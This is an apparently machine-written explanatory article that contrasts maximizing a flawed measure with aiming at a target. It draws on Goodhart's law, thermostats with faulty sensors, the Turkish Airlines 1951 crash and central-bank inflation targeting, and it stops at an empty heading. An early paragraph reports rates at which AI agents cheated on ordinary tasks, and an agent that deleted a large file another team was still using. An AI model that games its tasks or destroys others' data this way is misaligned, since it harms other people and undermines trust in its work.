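# Target-matching objectives in control, economics and machine learning

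## Maximizing a flawed measure, and what it means to aim at a target instead

A target-matching objective is an instruction to bring a measured quantity to a stated level, or to reproduce a stated distribution of outcomes, rather than the more familiar instruction to push the quantity as high as possible. A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room near 20 °C instead of heating it as far as the boiler allows. Central banks aim at a rate of inflation, some firms at a volume of sales, and some machine-learning systems at a whole distribution of outputs. Such objectives are of interest partly because almost every measure is flawed for some outcomes, and an agent that maximizes the measure hard enough tends to reach those outcomes.

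An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a thermostat or a computer program. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The true value of an action is what the agent's designer or employer cares about. Usually nobody can measure that directly, so the agent acts on a proxy score, a measured quantity that tracks the true value imperfectly. In machine learning, the proxy score is often a reward, a number that a program receives after it acts and is trained to increase. An exploit is an action with a good proxy score and a bad true value.

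Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that proxies are unavoidable in most real applications of machine learning, because high-level human goals are hard to state exactly in mathematics. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people use it for control. The law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about British monetary policy.

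Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that opened in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

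### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Garrabrant (2017) pointed out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated each with height and basketball.

Players picked for a team on height alone will probably be better than average, because height helps, but worse than their height suggests. This is regressional failure. A high score comes partly from high value and partly from error, so selecting on the score selects for both. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the simplest case as s = v + ε, where s is the score, v is the true value and ε is normally distributed noise. If v is also normal, and both v and ε have mean zero and the same spread, an action that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four variants. Expected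 value still rises with the score, so the top-scoring action is still the best choice, and an agent that aimed for a lower score would lose expected value.

Knowing how the noise is distributed can help in choosing between scores. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the true value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 10.3 then almost certainly means a value of 0.3, because the alternative is a value of 20.3. A score of −8 almost certainly means a value of 2, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

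Extremal failure is worse. At extreme scores, the usual relation between score and value may no longer hold. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric version, in which a cloud of points slopes upward to the right, with score on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical, and no point can lie outside a large circle around the middle of the cloud. The highest-scoring of a handful of points will usually have a good value too, but the highest-scoring of an astronomical number will lie near the rightmost edge of the circle, where the value is only average. Demski and Garrabrant note that weak optimization pressure may give no warning of this. The relation can also fail for a more mundane reason, which Manheim and Garrabrant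 illustrate with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.

In causal failure, an agent raises the score by some means other than improving the true value. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball, but practice will improve their skill without making them taller. The purest case in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who raises grades by altering them, without the students learning anything. This is tampering, which means changing the reading, or the state it depends on, without achieving what the reading stands for.

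Adversarial failure needs a second party. Once players know that a scout recruits by height, some will lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a supposed case in colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. The second party can also be a plan or program. Demski and Garrabrant expect a search through a large enough space of possible plans or programs to turn up some that work against the searcher.

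They also list the four failures roughly in the order they appear as pressure on the measure grows: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Against extremal failure, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it lies in a drastically different domain from the one where people learned to trust the measure. This amounts to aiming at a target. A target offers less protection against tampering and lying, because a player can claim to be 6 feet 8 as easily as 7 feet, and a teacher can write in a B as easily as an A.

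The effect of pressure shows up well in a small model by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. There are five possible outputs. An agent draws some number of them from its base distribution, which is its trusted starting behaviour, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The best output has a true value of 0.90 and a score of 0.80, and turns up in 16% of draws. The output with the top score, 1.00, has a true value of only 0.10, but it turns up just five times in 1,000. Wahi's numbers give these averages:

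| Outputs drawn | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting from ten draws more than doubles the true value, but selecting from a hundred leaves it slightly below where it started, even though the score is still rising. Wahi then moves the flaw, giving a score of 0.90 to a worthless output that makes up half of the base distribution. Selection now does harm from the start, even in moderation, because the exploit was already common before any selection.

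### Four objectives side by side

Write s for the proxy score, t for a target, π for the policy and q for a distribution worth imitating. An agent might then have any of these instructions:

| Instruction | Formula | What a score above t earns |
|---|---|---|
| Push the score as high as possible | maximize the average of s | more credit, without limit |
| Reach at least t | maximize the probability that s ≥ t | the same credit as t itself |
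| Hit t | minimize the average of (s − t)² | a penalty that grows with the overshoot |
| Reproduce a distribution | minimize D(π, q) | nothing as such; π should produce such scores as often as q does |

"Reach at least t" makes t an aspiration level, a score that counts as good enough. This is a capped objective, because scores above t earn no further credit. "Hit t" makes t a setpoint, a value at which to hold the score. This is a two-sided objective, because overshooting is penalized as much as falling short. Squared error also penalizes spread, because the average of (s − t)², where s is the score, equals the squared distance of the average score from t plus the variance of the score. For example, a policy that alternates between scores of 0 and 16 averages 8 but misses a target of 8 by 8 points every time.

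In the last objective, D stands for a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Machine learning mostly uses the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under π than under q. This objective need not include the proxy score.

All three targets can be written as maximizations. "Reach at least t" means maximizing a quantity that equals 1 when s ≥ t and 0 otherwise. "Hit t" means maximizing −(s − t)², and "reproduce q" means maximizing −D(π, q). More generally, Maier and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm that minimizes any loss L could equally well maximize a transform of it, such as exp(−L).

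However, the transform has to be applied to the objective as a whole, because applying it to each outcome before averaging can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose the target is 8 and the agent chooses between a certain score of 6 and a coin toss between 8 and 5. The certain 6 has a squared error of 4 and the toss averages 4.5, so an agent that minimizes average squared error takes the 6. If exp(−L) is applied to each outcome before averaging, the 6 gets about 0.02 and the toss about 0.50, so an agent that maximizes this average takes the toss.

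Saying that an agent maximizes something is not very informative, since even a thermostat does so on a suitable description. The important details are where the objective rises with the score, where it is flat, where it falls, and where the exploits lie on that curve. When the objective is the score itself, it rises everywhere, and an exploit that scores 100 counts for ten times as much as an honest action that scores 10. A cap removes that advantage but gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest action. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, a regulator permits every state whose score reaches some threshold, and they find that this is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure, even without a maximizer. Only an objective that falls again beyond the target t gives the agent a reason to avoid an extreme score.

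The shape of the objective also determines which errors in the measure do damage. Wahi observes that a proxy which overstates every output by the same constant still ranks the outputs correctly, so the error doesn't hurt a maximizer. It does hurt an agent with a setpoint, because if the score reads 2 points too high, an agent that holds the score at 8 is holding the true value at 6.

A formula describes what the designer asked for, but a trained program may not do it. Maier and colleagues argue that training almost never produces a program that satisfies its objective exactly, because the program learns from finite data with limited capacity and computing time. A program trained to hit t will therefore sometimes miss for reasons unrelated to the choice of target.

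### A thousand actions and one exploit

Maximizing a measure can be disastrous even if the measure is wrong about only one state of the world. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a world with finitely many states, where people value each state between 0 and 1, do not value all states alike, and regard none as a perfect 1. In such a world, at least one proxy that misvalues only a single state will lead a sufficiently powerful maximizer to the worst state of all. The theorem does not show that every flawed proxy would do this, or how often training would produce one that does.

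Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but 1.0 to the crash, so it crashes the trains if it maximizes value. With a setpoint of 0.9, it would send both trains straight.

Suppose that of every 1,000 actions drawn from a base distribution, 999 are ordinary, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a true value equal to the score. The remaining one is an exploit with a score of 100 and a true value of −1,000. The ordinary actions have an average true value of 5, but the exploit lowers the average for the whole distribution to about 4.0 (0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000).

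Suppose that an agent with a target chooses at random among the actions that meet it, each in proportion to its frequency in the base distribution:

| Instruction | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| Maximize the score | 100% | −1,000 |
| Score at least 8 | 0.5% | 4.0 |
| Score between 7.5 and 8.5 | 0% | 8.0 |
| Score between 7.5 and 8.5, exploit reports 8 | 1.0% | −2.0 |

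The maximizer takes the exploit every time, since no ordinary action scores above 10.

A target of "at least 8" gives equal credit to the exploit and to about 200 ordinary actions that average 9, so the outcome depends on how the agent chooses among them. If it chooses at random, it picks the exploit about once in 200 times. That is five times as often as in the base distribution, which cancels the entire gain from excluding the poorer ordinary actions. If the agent breaks ties by choosing the higher score, it is a maximizer again and the cap has no effect.

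A target range of 7.5 to 8.5 excludes the exploit and leaves about 100 ordinary actions with an average true value of 8.0. That average is 2 points less than the value of the best ordinary action, which is worth 10. Whoever sets the target has to know roughly which scores ordinary actions can reach. An agent that minimizes (s − t)², where s is the score and t is the target, takes the exploit whenever t is above 55, because the exploit's score of 100 is then closer to the target than the best ordinary score of 10.

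The band also relies on the exploit scoring 100. If the agent can make it score 8, the exploit joins the 100 or so ordinary actions inside the band, and the average true value drops to −2.0. "At least 8" still yields about 4.0 on the same actions, because it admits more ordinary actions and the exploit is a smaller share of the total. Minimizing (s − 8)² does even worse than the band. If the exploit scores exactly 8 and every ordinary action misses by even a hundredth of a point, the agent takes the exploit every time.

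## A thermostat with a faulty sensor

A thermostat is about the simplest agent with a setpoint. Its proxy score is its sensor reading, while the people in the room care about the actual temperature. Control engineering has exact results on how well such devices hold a target and how much harm a wrong reading does.

A thermostat works by negative feedback. It subtracts the temperature reading from the setpoint to get an error, then supplies more heat when the reading is too low and less when it is too high. A central bank uses the same principle when it raises interest rates because inflation is above target.

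### How a controller reaches its setpoint

Suppose that it is 5°C outside, the setpoint is 20°C, and each unit of heat keeps the room 1°C warmer than the outdoors. Under proportional control, the heat is a fixed multiple of the error. If the multiple is 4, the room temperature x settles where

x = 5 + 4 × (20 − x), which gives x = (5 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 17.

At 17°C the error is 3°C, so the heater supplies 12 units, which is just enough to hold the room at 17°C. The room cannot stay at 20°C, because at that temperature the error is zero and the heater is off.

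The multiple is the loop gain, the number of degrees of warming that one degree of error eventually produces. The shortfall here is 15/(1 + gain) degrees, so a gain of 14 would cut it to 1°C. However, rooms and sensors take time to respond, and a controller with a high gain overcorrects in the meantime. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example in which the output falls short of the requested change by 50%, 33% and 17% at gains of 1, 2 and 5. The output oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

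Another way to remove the shortfall is to add a constant 15 units of heat, which is exactly right for this room on this day. Operators of early controllers adjusted such a constant by hand. But if the outdoor temperature falls to 0°C and nobody changes the constant, the room settles at 19°C.

Integral action makes the adjustment automatically. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds a multiple of that total to the heat:

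heat = 4 × (present error) + c × (accumulated error), where c is a positive constant.

The accumulated term grows while the reading is below 20°C and shrinks while it is above. It stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the system settles, the reading is exactly 20°C. In this room the term ends up supplying all 15 units. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0°C, the term rises to 20 units, and nobody needs to know how well the walls hold heat. Åström and Murray's proof of this result assumes that the process has an equilibrium, but not that it is linear or stays the same over time.

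This combination is standard in industry. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were PID controllers. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing.

Integral action can cancel an unknown constant influence because its accumulated total can hold any constant value once the error is gone. Francis and Wonham (1975) generalized this idea in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. Roughly, if a controller cancels an outside influence completely, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a regular daily wave, integral action alone leaves a small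 daily wave in the room temperature. Removing that wave entirely requires a component that can itself oscillate with a 24-hour period.

The 1975 theorem covers linear systems, small parameter changes of specified types, and regulators that keep the loop stable. Wonham (2018) asserts the principle for a much wider class of systems. The model represents the outside signals and need not describe the room. Under the theorem, the controller also needs feedback of the regulated variable itself, which here is the real temperature. A thermostat with a faulty sensor lacks that feedback.

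### A sensor that reads 2° high

Suppose the sensor always reads 2°C too high. Integral action still brings the reading to exactly 20°C, so the room settles at 18°C. The room is too cold by the same amount as the sensor's error, and a more powerful heater or more running time would not change that.

With proportional control alone, the room would settle at 15.4°C instead of 17°C, so only 1.6°C of the sensor's 2°C error would affect the room's temperature. *Advanced PID Control* (2006), a textbook by Åström and Hägglund, gives the general formula in its chapter *Controller Design*. With a loop gain of L, a sensor error of n shifts the true value by −nL/(1 + L). Integral action makes the gain infinite for constant signals, so L/(1 + L) becomes 1 and the better controller passes on the sensor's whole error.

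This is one side of a trade-off that applies to every linear feedback controller. Let the sensitivity, S, be the fraction of an outside disturbance that still reaches the room, and let the complementary sensitivity, T, be the fraction of a sensor error that does. The two always sum to one. For the proportional controller with a gain of 4, S is 1/5 and T is 4/5. Integral action reduces S to 0 for constant disturbances and therefore raises T to 1. The controller has only the reading, so it can't distinguish a reading that is 2°C too high because the sun is out from one that is 2°C too high because the sensor is wrong.

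Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that S + T = 1 holds separately at every frequency, so engineers can choose a different balance between S and T at each one. Disturbances such as the weather are mostly slow, while sensor noise is mostly fast. A controller with a high gain for slow signals and a low gain for fast ones can therefore correct for the weather and mostly ignore the noise. This doesn't help against a constant sensor bias, which is the slowest possible signal. In a broad class of linear systems, lowering S at some frequencies also raises it at others, which Dahleh and colleagues call the waterbed effect.

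### A sensor that sticks

A sensor that stops responding does far more damage than one with a constant bias. Suppose it sticks at 15°C while the room is warming up in the morning. The measured error stays at 5°C whatever the heater does. The accumulated error therefore grows by 5 degree-hours every hour without limit, eventually driving the heater to full power and keeping it there. If the heater can supply at most 30 units, the room ends up at 35°C.

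The regulator now behaves like a maximizer. Its objective still penalizes both overshooting and undershooting, but the penalties apply to the reading, which never overshoots. A setpoint restrains a controller only as long as the controller's actions move the reading. The proof that integral action reaches its target doesn't apply here, because it assumes an equilibrium and the system has none with this sensor.

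| Sensor | Room under proportional control | Room with integral action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17°C | 20°C |
| Reads 2°C high | 15.4°C | 18°C |
| Stuck at 15°C | 25°C | 35°C (full power) |
| Stuck at 25°C | 5°C (heater off) | 5°C (heater off) |

Proportional control does better with the sensor stuck at 15°C, because an error of 5°C never produces more than 20 units of heat. Accumulating the error makes the controller accurate when the sensor works, but it also makes the heat keep increasing when the sensor is stuck below the target.

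In practice, the limits of the actuator (the part that acts on the world, here the heater) cap the damage. But these limits cause another problem, even with a perfect sensor. Åström and Murray explain that when an actuator reaches its limit, the feedback loop is broken because the actuator's output no longer depends on the sensor reading. The accumulated error keeps growing, which engineers call integral windup. They simulate a car on cruise control at 20 metres per second that meets a 6° slope. The throttle opens fully, but the car still slows down. By the time it is back at the set speed, about 20 seconds later, the accumulated term is so large that the controller's command still exceeds full throttle. The car overshoots and takes about another 15 seconds to settle.

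The usual remedy is to feed the gap between the commanded and the actual throttle back into the accumulated term, so that the command stays close to the limit. In the simulation this removes the large overshoot. It would also help the room, but only after someone repairs the sensor, because the heater runs at full power while the sensor is stuck, with or without the remedy. Eight hours stuck at 15°C add 40 degree-hours of false error to the accumulated term, and without the remedy only readings above 20°C can reduce it. The remedy lets the heater back off soon after the sensor recovers.

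### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots, and injured 120. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traced the loss of engine power to the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by timing radio echoes and falsely showed −8 feet during the approach.

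Two of the automatic systems on board were regulators, like the thermostat. The autothrottle varied engine thrust to hold the speed the crew had selected. The right-hand autopilot held the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, and used the right radio altimeter, which was reading correctly.

The false reading caused harm through the autothrottle's mode logic, the yes-or-no conditions that determine what the autothrottle does. Just before touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare", in which it stops holding the speed and cuts the thrust to idle. It enters this mode when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is in a speed mode, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. As the aircraft began its descent from 2,000 feet, the reading of −8 feet satisfied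 the first condition and a normal approach satisfied the others.

The false reading of −8 feet switched off the regulator that was holding the speed. The autopilot, whose altimeter was correct, kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell. Unlike the regulator in the stuck thermostat, no controller here was acting to bring the false reading to a setpoint.

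The aircraft fell below its selected speed of 144 knots at about 750 feet. A stall warning shook the control columns 24 seconds later, at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

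The Dutch Safety Board attributed the accident to a combination of causes. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up to meet the glide path from above, so it had to lose height and speed anyway, and the idle thrust looked normal at first. Below 1,000 feet, the crew were still preparing for the landing, although the airline's rules required them to break off the approach, and they missed a flashing speed display. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, classed the event as an "automation surprise".

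The Dutch Safety Board counted 148 false readings in this aircraft's 1,143 flights over the ten months before the accident, and found two earlier flights on which the autothrottle had entered retard flare mode. It could not establish a single cause for the false readings. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two cases from another operator, in which the mode came on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in.

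### What the remedies assume

A backup sensor that takes over only when the main one detects its own fault can't protect against faults the main one misses. The 737 had two radio altimeters, each with its own antennas and computer, but the autothrottle used the left one unless the left system marked its own data as unusable. The left system marked the −8 as "normal", so the correct reading from the right one never reached the autothrottle.

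Comparing the two readings works better. From 2006, Boeing equipped new aircraft with software that blocked the retard flare mode if the altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it, and in the Dutch Safety Board's tests it did not always prevent the unwanted mode. A controller also can't tell which sensor is wrong just because two disagree. With three, it can follow the majority, provided that the sensors rarely fail together, which may not hold when they share a design and an environment. Turkish Airlines suspected moisture and corrosion in the altimeter antennas, and all four antennas sat in a row under the fuselage.

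A plausibility check is meant to reject readings that cannot be true, but it works only if its bounds are tight enough. When the aircraft is on the ground, valid altimeter readings run from −2 to −6 feet, so −8 could not be a real height, yet the system accepted anything down to −20. The equipment that receives the data must also ignore readings that fail the check. The Dutch Safety Board found that one make of autothrottle could enter retard flare mode based on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable.

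A range check would not catch a reading that is 2°C too high, because any sensible range for a living room would include it. A stuck sensor is easier to catch, because the reading should rise when the heater has been on full for an hour. But when it is −15°C outside, a heater limited to 30 units can only hold the room at 15°C, so the reading stays at 15°C with the heater at full power, just as with the stuck sensor. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs a second measurement or a model of how the room responds to heat. Integral action was attractive partly because it made such a model unnecessary.

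Limiting the heater's output helps even if nobody knows the sensor is faulty. If the heater can supply at most 20 units, a stuck sensor can overheat the room to 25°C but not to 35°C when it is 5°C outside. However, the same limit keeps the room from reaching 20°C when it is below freezing outside. A fixed limit is only useful if harmful outputs lie outside the range that normal operation needs, and on flight 1951 they did not. Idle thrust is correct a few feet above the runway but dangerous at several hundred feet, so a limit would have had to depend on height, which the altimeter was measuring incorrectly. The airspeed reading was correct, and the Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning. Such a warning depends on the airspeed sensor working and the pilots responding in time.

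## A central bank that aims at 2% inflation

A central bank that targets inflation raises or lowers a short-term interest rate to try to hold inflation at a setpoint, which is 2% in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada. The reading is the yearly change in a price index. People and firms change their behaviour when the bank changes its policy, whereas a room warms in the same way whatever the thermostat's setting. Central banks learned how much this matters when they earlier targeted the growth of the money supply.

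### Goodhart's law and the money targets

In 1971 the British authorities stopped limiting bank lending directly and began to rely on interest rates. Statistics from the 1960s had shown a fairly stable relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, so raising rates seemed likely to slow the growth of money by a predictable amount. Instead, banks used their new freedom to compete for deposits by paying higher interest. Higher rates then no longer discouraged people from holding money in a bank, and the broad money supply grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years. Goodhart (1984), who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

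Goodhart presented that paper in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...", as quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed many relationships anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in those the authorities had chosen as targets. He also repeats the remark "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us", attributed to Gerald Bouey, then governor of the Bank of Canada.

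The British government nevertheless put a money target at the centre of its policy in 1980. It aimed for growth of 7 to 11% in 1980/81 in sterling M3, a measure that counted cash and sterling bank deposits. *The origins of the Budget in 1980* describes how growth overshot the target within months. Since 1973 a scheme called the corset had penalized banks whose deposits grew too fast. Banks had got round it by arranging for companies to borrow directly from investors, with the bank as guarantor, and this lending did not count towards sterling M3. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, the lending returned to the banks' books and sterling M3 rose by about 5% in July alone. Growth over the whole target period was close to 20%.

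Inflation fell anyway, from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, while unemployment rose to about 3 million. High interest rates and a strong pound were squeezing the economy, even though policy looked loose by the money figures. A bank that insisted on hitting the money target would have squeezed the economy harder.

The relation between money and spending depends on velocity, the number of times a year that the average pound changes hands. If velocity is steady, 10% more money goes with 10% more spending. If velocity falls by 8%, the same 10% goes with only about 1% more spending. Economics Observatory attributes the failure of the British targets to unpredictable velocity. *The 1981 Budget* finds that experience in the 1970s had led many senior officials to doubt tight control of broad money. Even so, the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, kept sterling M3, a broad measure, and set a new range of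 6 to 10%. According to Hansard (1981), he defended the choice by citing the measure's close links with public spending and borrowing. By the 1987 Budget, the numerical target was 2 to 6% for M0, a much narrower measure, and Hansard (1987) records that ministers also considered broad money and the exchange rate when setting interest rates.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation for such breakdowns. A statistical relation partly reflects what people expect, and what they expect depends on the policy in force when the data were collected. A new policy changes expectations and so changes the relation. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

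Suppose past data show that unemployment is 1 point lower whenever inflation is 2 points higher. A central bank that wants more jobs might let inflation rise from 2% to 4%. At first, prices rise faster than wages and firms hire more people. But once unions and employers expect 4% inflation, they write it into their pay agreements and the extra hiring stops. Unemployment returns to where it was, and inflation stays at 4%.

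A statistical relation can also disappear because control is working. In a house with a good thermostat, the heater works harder on cold days and the room stays at 20°C, so heat output and indoor temperature are uncorrelated. An observer might wrongly conclude that the heater has no effect. Similarly, if a central bank used interest rates to offset every disturbance to inflation, inflation would be uncorrelated with interest rates.

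### From money to inflation

A money target controls inflation only if the bank can control the money supply and the money supply keeps a stable relation to inflation. A direct inflation target removes the need for that stable relation. The bank can still use money growth as evidence about inflation, and can give it less weight when it stops predicting inflation well. New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target around 1990. Canada followed in 1991, and Britain in October 1992, a month after a currency crisis forced it to give up its exchange-rate target.

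Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, so a central bank that waited for inflation to move would always act too late. Central banks therefore act on a forecast. The forecast is also an intermediate measure, and forecasting models break down for the reasons Lucas gave, but a bank can replace its model without changing its target.

According to Monetary Frameworks, a catalogue of monetary regimes, Britain mostly attained its inflation targets between 1997 and 2023, with overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021. This record is much better than that of the money targets, but the inflation target may not be the only reason. Inflation was also low for most of that period in the United States, which had no formal 2% goal until 2012.

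Inflation is a proxy score. When Canada renewed its target in November 2026, the government and the Bank of Canada (2026) agreed that monetary policy exists to promote the economic and financial well-being of Canadians, and that it can best do this by keeping inflation low, stable and predictable.

### Why 2% and not as low as possible

Economists usually write the objective of an inflation-targeting bank as a loss to minimize:

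loss = (π − π*)² + λy²

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level that the economy can sustain. The weight λ sets how much the bank cares about output. A bank with λ = 0 cares only about inflation. Suppose λ is 0.5, the target is 2%, and a jump in oil prices has pushed inflation to 4%. Leaving output alone gives a loss of 4. If the bank could bring inflation down to 3% by pushing output 1% below its sustainable level, the loss would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it pushed output 2% below that level to bring inflation down to 2%, the loss would be 2. The best policy therefore lets inflation miss the target for a while.

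Because the deviation from 2% is squared, inflation of 0% is as bad as inflation of 4%. Under an instruction to make inflation as low as possible, 0% would be better than 2%, and −5% would be better still. Falling prices increase the real burden of debts and limit how much the bank can do in a recession. Interest rates cannot go far below zero, since people can hold cash instead. Borrowing decisions depend on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If people expect inflation of 2%, the bank can lower the real rate to about −2% in a recession, but if they expect prices to fall by 2% a year, it cannot lower the real rate much below +2%.

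A positive target can also compensate for a price index that overstates inflation, since a central bank that knows roughly the size of the error can set its target that much higher. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate and led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

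The output gap is much harder to measure than inflation. The US Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* gives a numerical goal for inflation but none for employment, because nobody can measure the maximum sustainable level of employment directly and it changes over time. A central bank that overestimated sustainable output by 2% would mistake a normal economy for a slump and keep interest rates too low.

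### Raising interest rates by more than inflation

Suppose that people expect inflation to continue at its present rate. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% and the bank raises its interest rate from 3% to 4%, the real rate falls from 1% to 0%. Borrowing becomes cheaper even though the bank raised its rate, so people spend more and inflation rises further. To bring inflation down, the bank must raise its rate by more than the 2 points that inflation rose. Economists call this the Taylor principle, after John Taylor, whose 1993 rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation.

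In the United States in 2026, whether the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates enough depended on expected inflation. Between March and June, Fed officials raised their forecast of inflation at the end of the year from 2.7% to 3.6% (The Straits Times, *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review*, 2026). By September they had raised the interest rate by only a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75 to 4%. Warsh put August inflation at about 3.6% (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026), which made the real interest rate only about 0.3%. But in June officials expected inflation to fall to 2.3% in 2027, which would make the real rate about 1.6%. The small rate rise makes sense if the energy shock passes, but it is less than the Taylor principle requires if people come to expect 3.6% inflation.

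### Brainard's case for caution

A central bank does not know exactly how strongly its interest rate affects the economy. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out what it should do about that. Suppose that the bank wants to raise output by y*, and that an interest-rate cut of size u raises it by βu. The effect β is uncertain, with mean a and variance σ². The expected squared miss is then

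E[(βu − y*)²] = (au − y*)² + σ²u².

The second term is the variance of the result, which grows with the size of the move. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = a·y*/(a² + σ²).

If the bank knew the effect for certain, σ would be 0 and it would move the full distance, y*/a. With a = 1 and σ = 0.5, it moves only 80% of the way. For y* = 1 the figures are:

| Size of move, u | Squared miss of the average | Variance | Expected squared miss |
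|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The full move hits the target on average but misses by more in a typical case. The bank is cautious only because its loss is squared. A bank told to raise output as much as possible would maximize the average of βu, which is au. That average does not depend on the variance, so the bank would move as far as it could, however uncertain the effect was.

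Only some kinds of uncertainty call for a smaller move. If the bank knows β but not what other shocks will hit the economy, it should act as though its best forecast were certain, because the size of its move doesn't affect the spread of those shocks. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended that a central bank work out the response that would be best without uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) notes that he also admitted the result was not robust.

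It reverses, for example, when the bank is unsure how persistent inflation is. Suppose inflation is above target and the bank must decide how much of the excess to leave for next year. If it knows that half of what it leaves will persist, leaving 2 points means a miss of 1 point next year and a squared miss of 1. If the excess will instead either vanish or persist in full, with equal probability, the average miss is still 1 point, but the expected squared miss doubles to (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If the output lost by removing a point of inflation is as bad as a point of excess inflation, with both squared, the bank should remove 56% of the excess this year when it knows the persistence and 60% when it does not.

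The result can also reverse if the policy tends to work best when other shocks are bad. If c is the covariance between β and those shocks, the best move becomes (a·y* − c)/(a² + σ²). With a = 1, σ = 0.5 and y* = 1, the bank should move more than the full distance whenever c is below −0.25, because the policy's effect then helps offset the other shocks.

Expectations further weaken the case for caution. Researchers at the Banque de France point out a pitfall for central banks that follow Brainard's principle. If people know that the bank will respond weakly, they expect inflation to stay away from the target for longer, and firms set prices accordingly. The bank may then have to move its interest rate as far as an incautious bank would and still have inflation further from the target. Brainard's model assumes that the effect of policy, though uncertain, does not depend on the bank's rule,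 and this assumption is open to the Lucas critique.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

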